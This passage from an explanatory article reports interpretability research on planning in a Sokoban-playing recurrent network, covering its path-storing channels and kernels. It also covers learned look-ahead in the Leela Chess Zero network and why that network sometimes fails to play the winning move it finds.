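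The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them store planned paths. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will later move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 percent.

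They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for edits based on probes. For the channels that store the agent's own path, direct edits worked in 53.2 percent of cases and probe-based edits in 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues think probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

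The weights between the channels show how the plan forms. The network applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. If the "right" channel is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the next square to the right, which is where a push would take the box. Other kernels handle turns or extend paths backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers that stop a path from growing and can spread back along it to erase a dead end. If two routes remain, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other.

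These kernels contain part of a transition function, since they turn a position and a direction of movement into the next position. They also work on levels larger than the training levels. The network had trained only on 10×10 levels, but it solved a 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied the kernels' weights by 1.4. A table of solved training levels would have had no entry for the 40×40 level. However, this was a single level, and the network needed this adjustment to solve it.

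Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four other networks they trained separately. They say the network has only some components of a transition model. Its channels store paths rather than a series of complete future boards, and the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96. The channels predict the agent's later moves well, but this is weaker evidence than the kernels, because the agent would make those predictions true by following its plan.

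### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search uses a working model, because it applies the rules of chess to produce future positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network also looks ahead without the search. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the version they used has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it takes a single position and outputs a probability for each legal move.

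The researchers chose puzzles with one clearly best line of three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. This had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when the square was the one where the third move would end. Blocking the connection that carries information from that square to the square where the first move ends also had a large effect. A probe could also predict the third move from the network's activity.

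The interventions make it unlikely that the probe found only an incidental correlation. But a network can represent a later move without representing the position that the first two moves would produce, so these results come less close to testing the commuting condition than the Sokoban kernel results do. Jenner and colleagues say they don't know exactly how the look-ahead works and didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play.

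Even when the look-ahead succeeds, the network may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In nearly half of them, the right move led to a forced checkmate. Jenner and colleagues' three tests gave similar results on these puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects.

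The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers bias it towards safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they adjusted the network's activity to counteract this bias, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

The network also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97 percent of the puzzles, its estimate was more favorable for the position after the right move than after the move it had chosen. A program that used the rules of chess to make both moves and compared the network's estimates would therefore have picked the right move almost every time.
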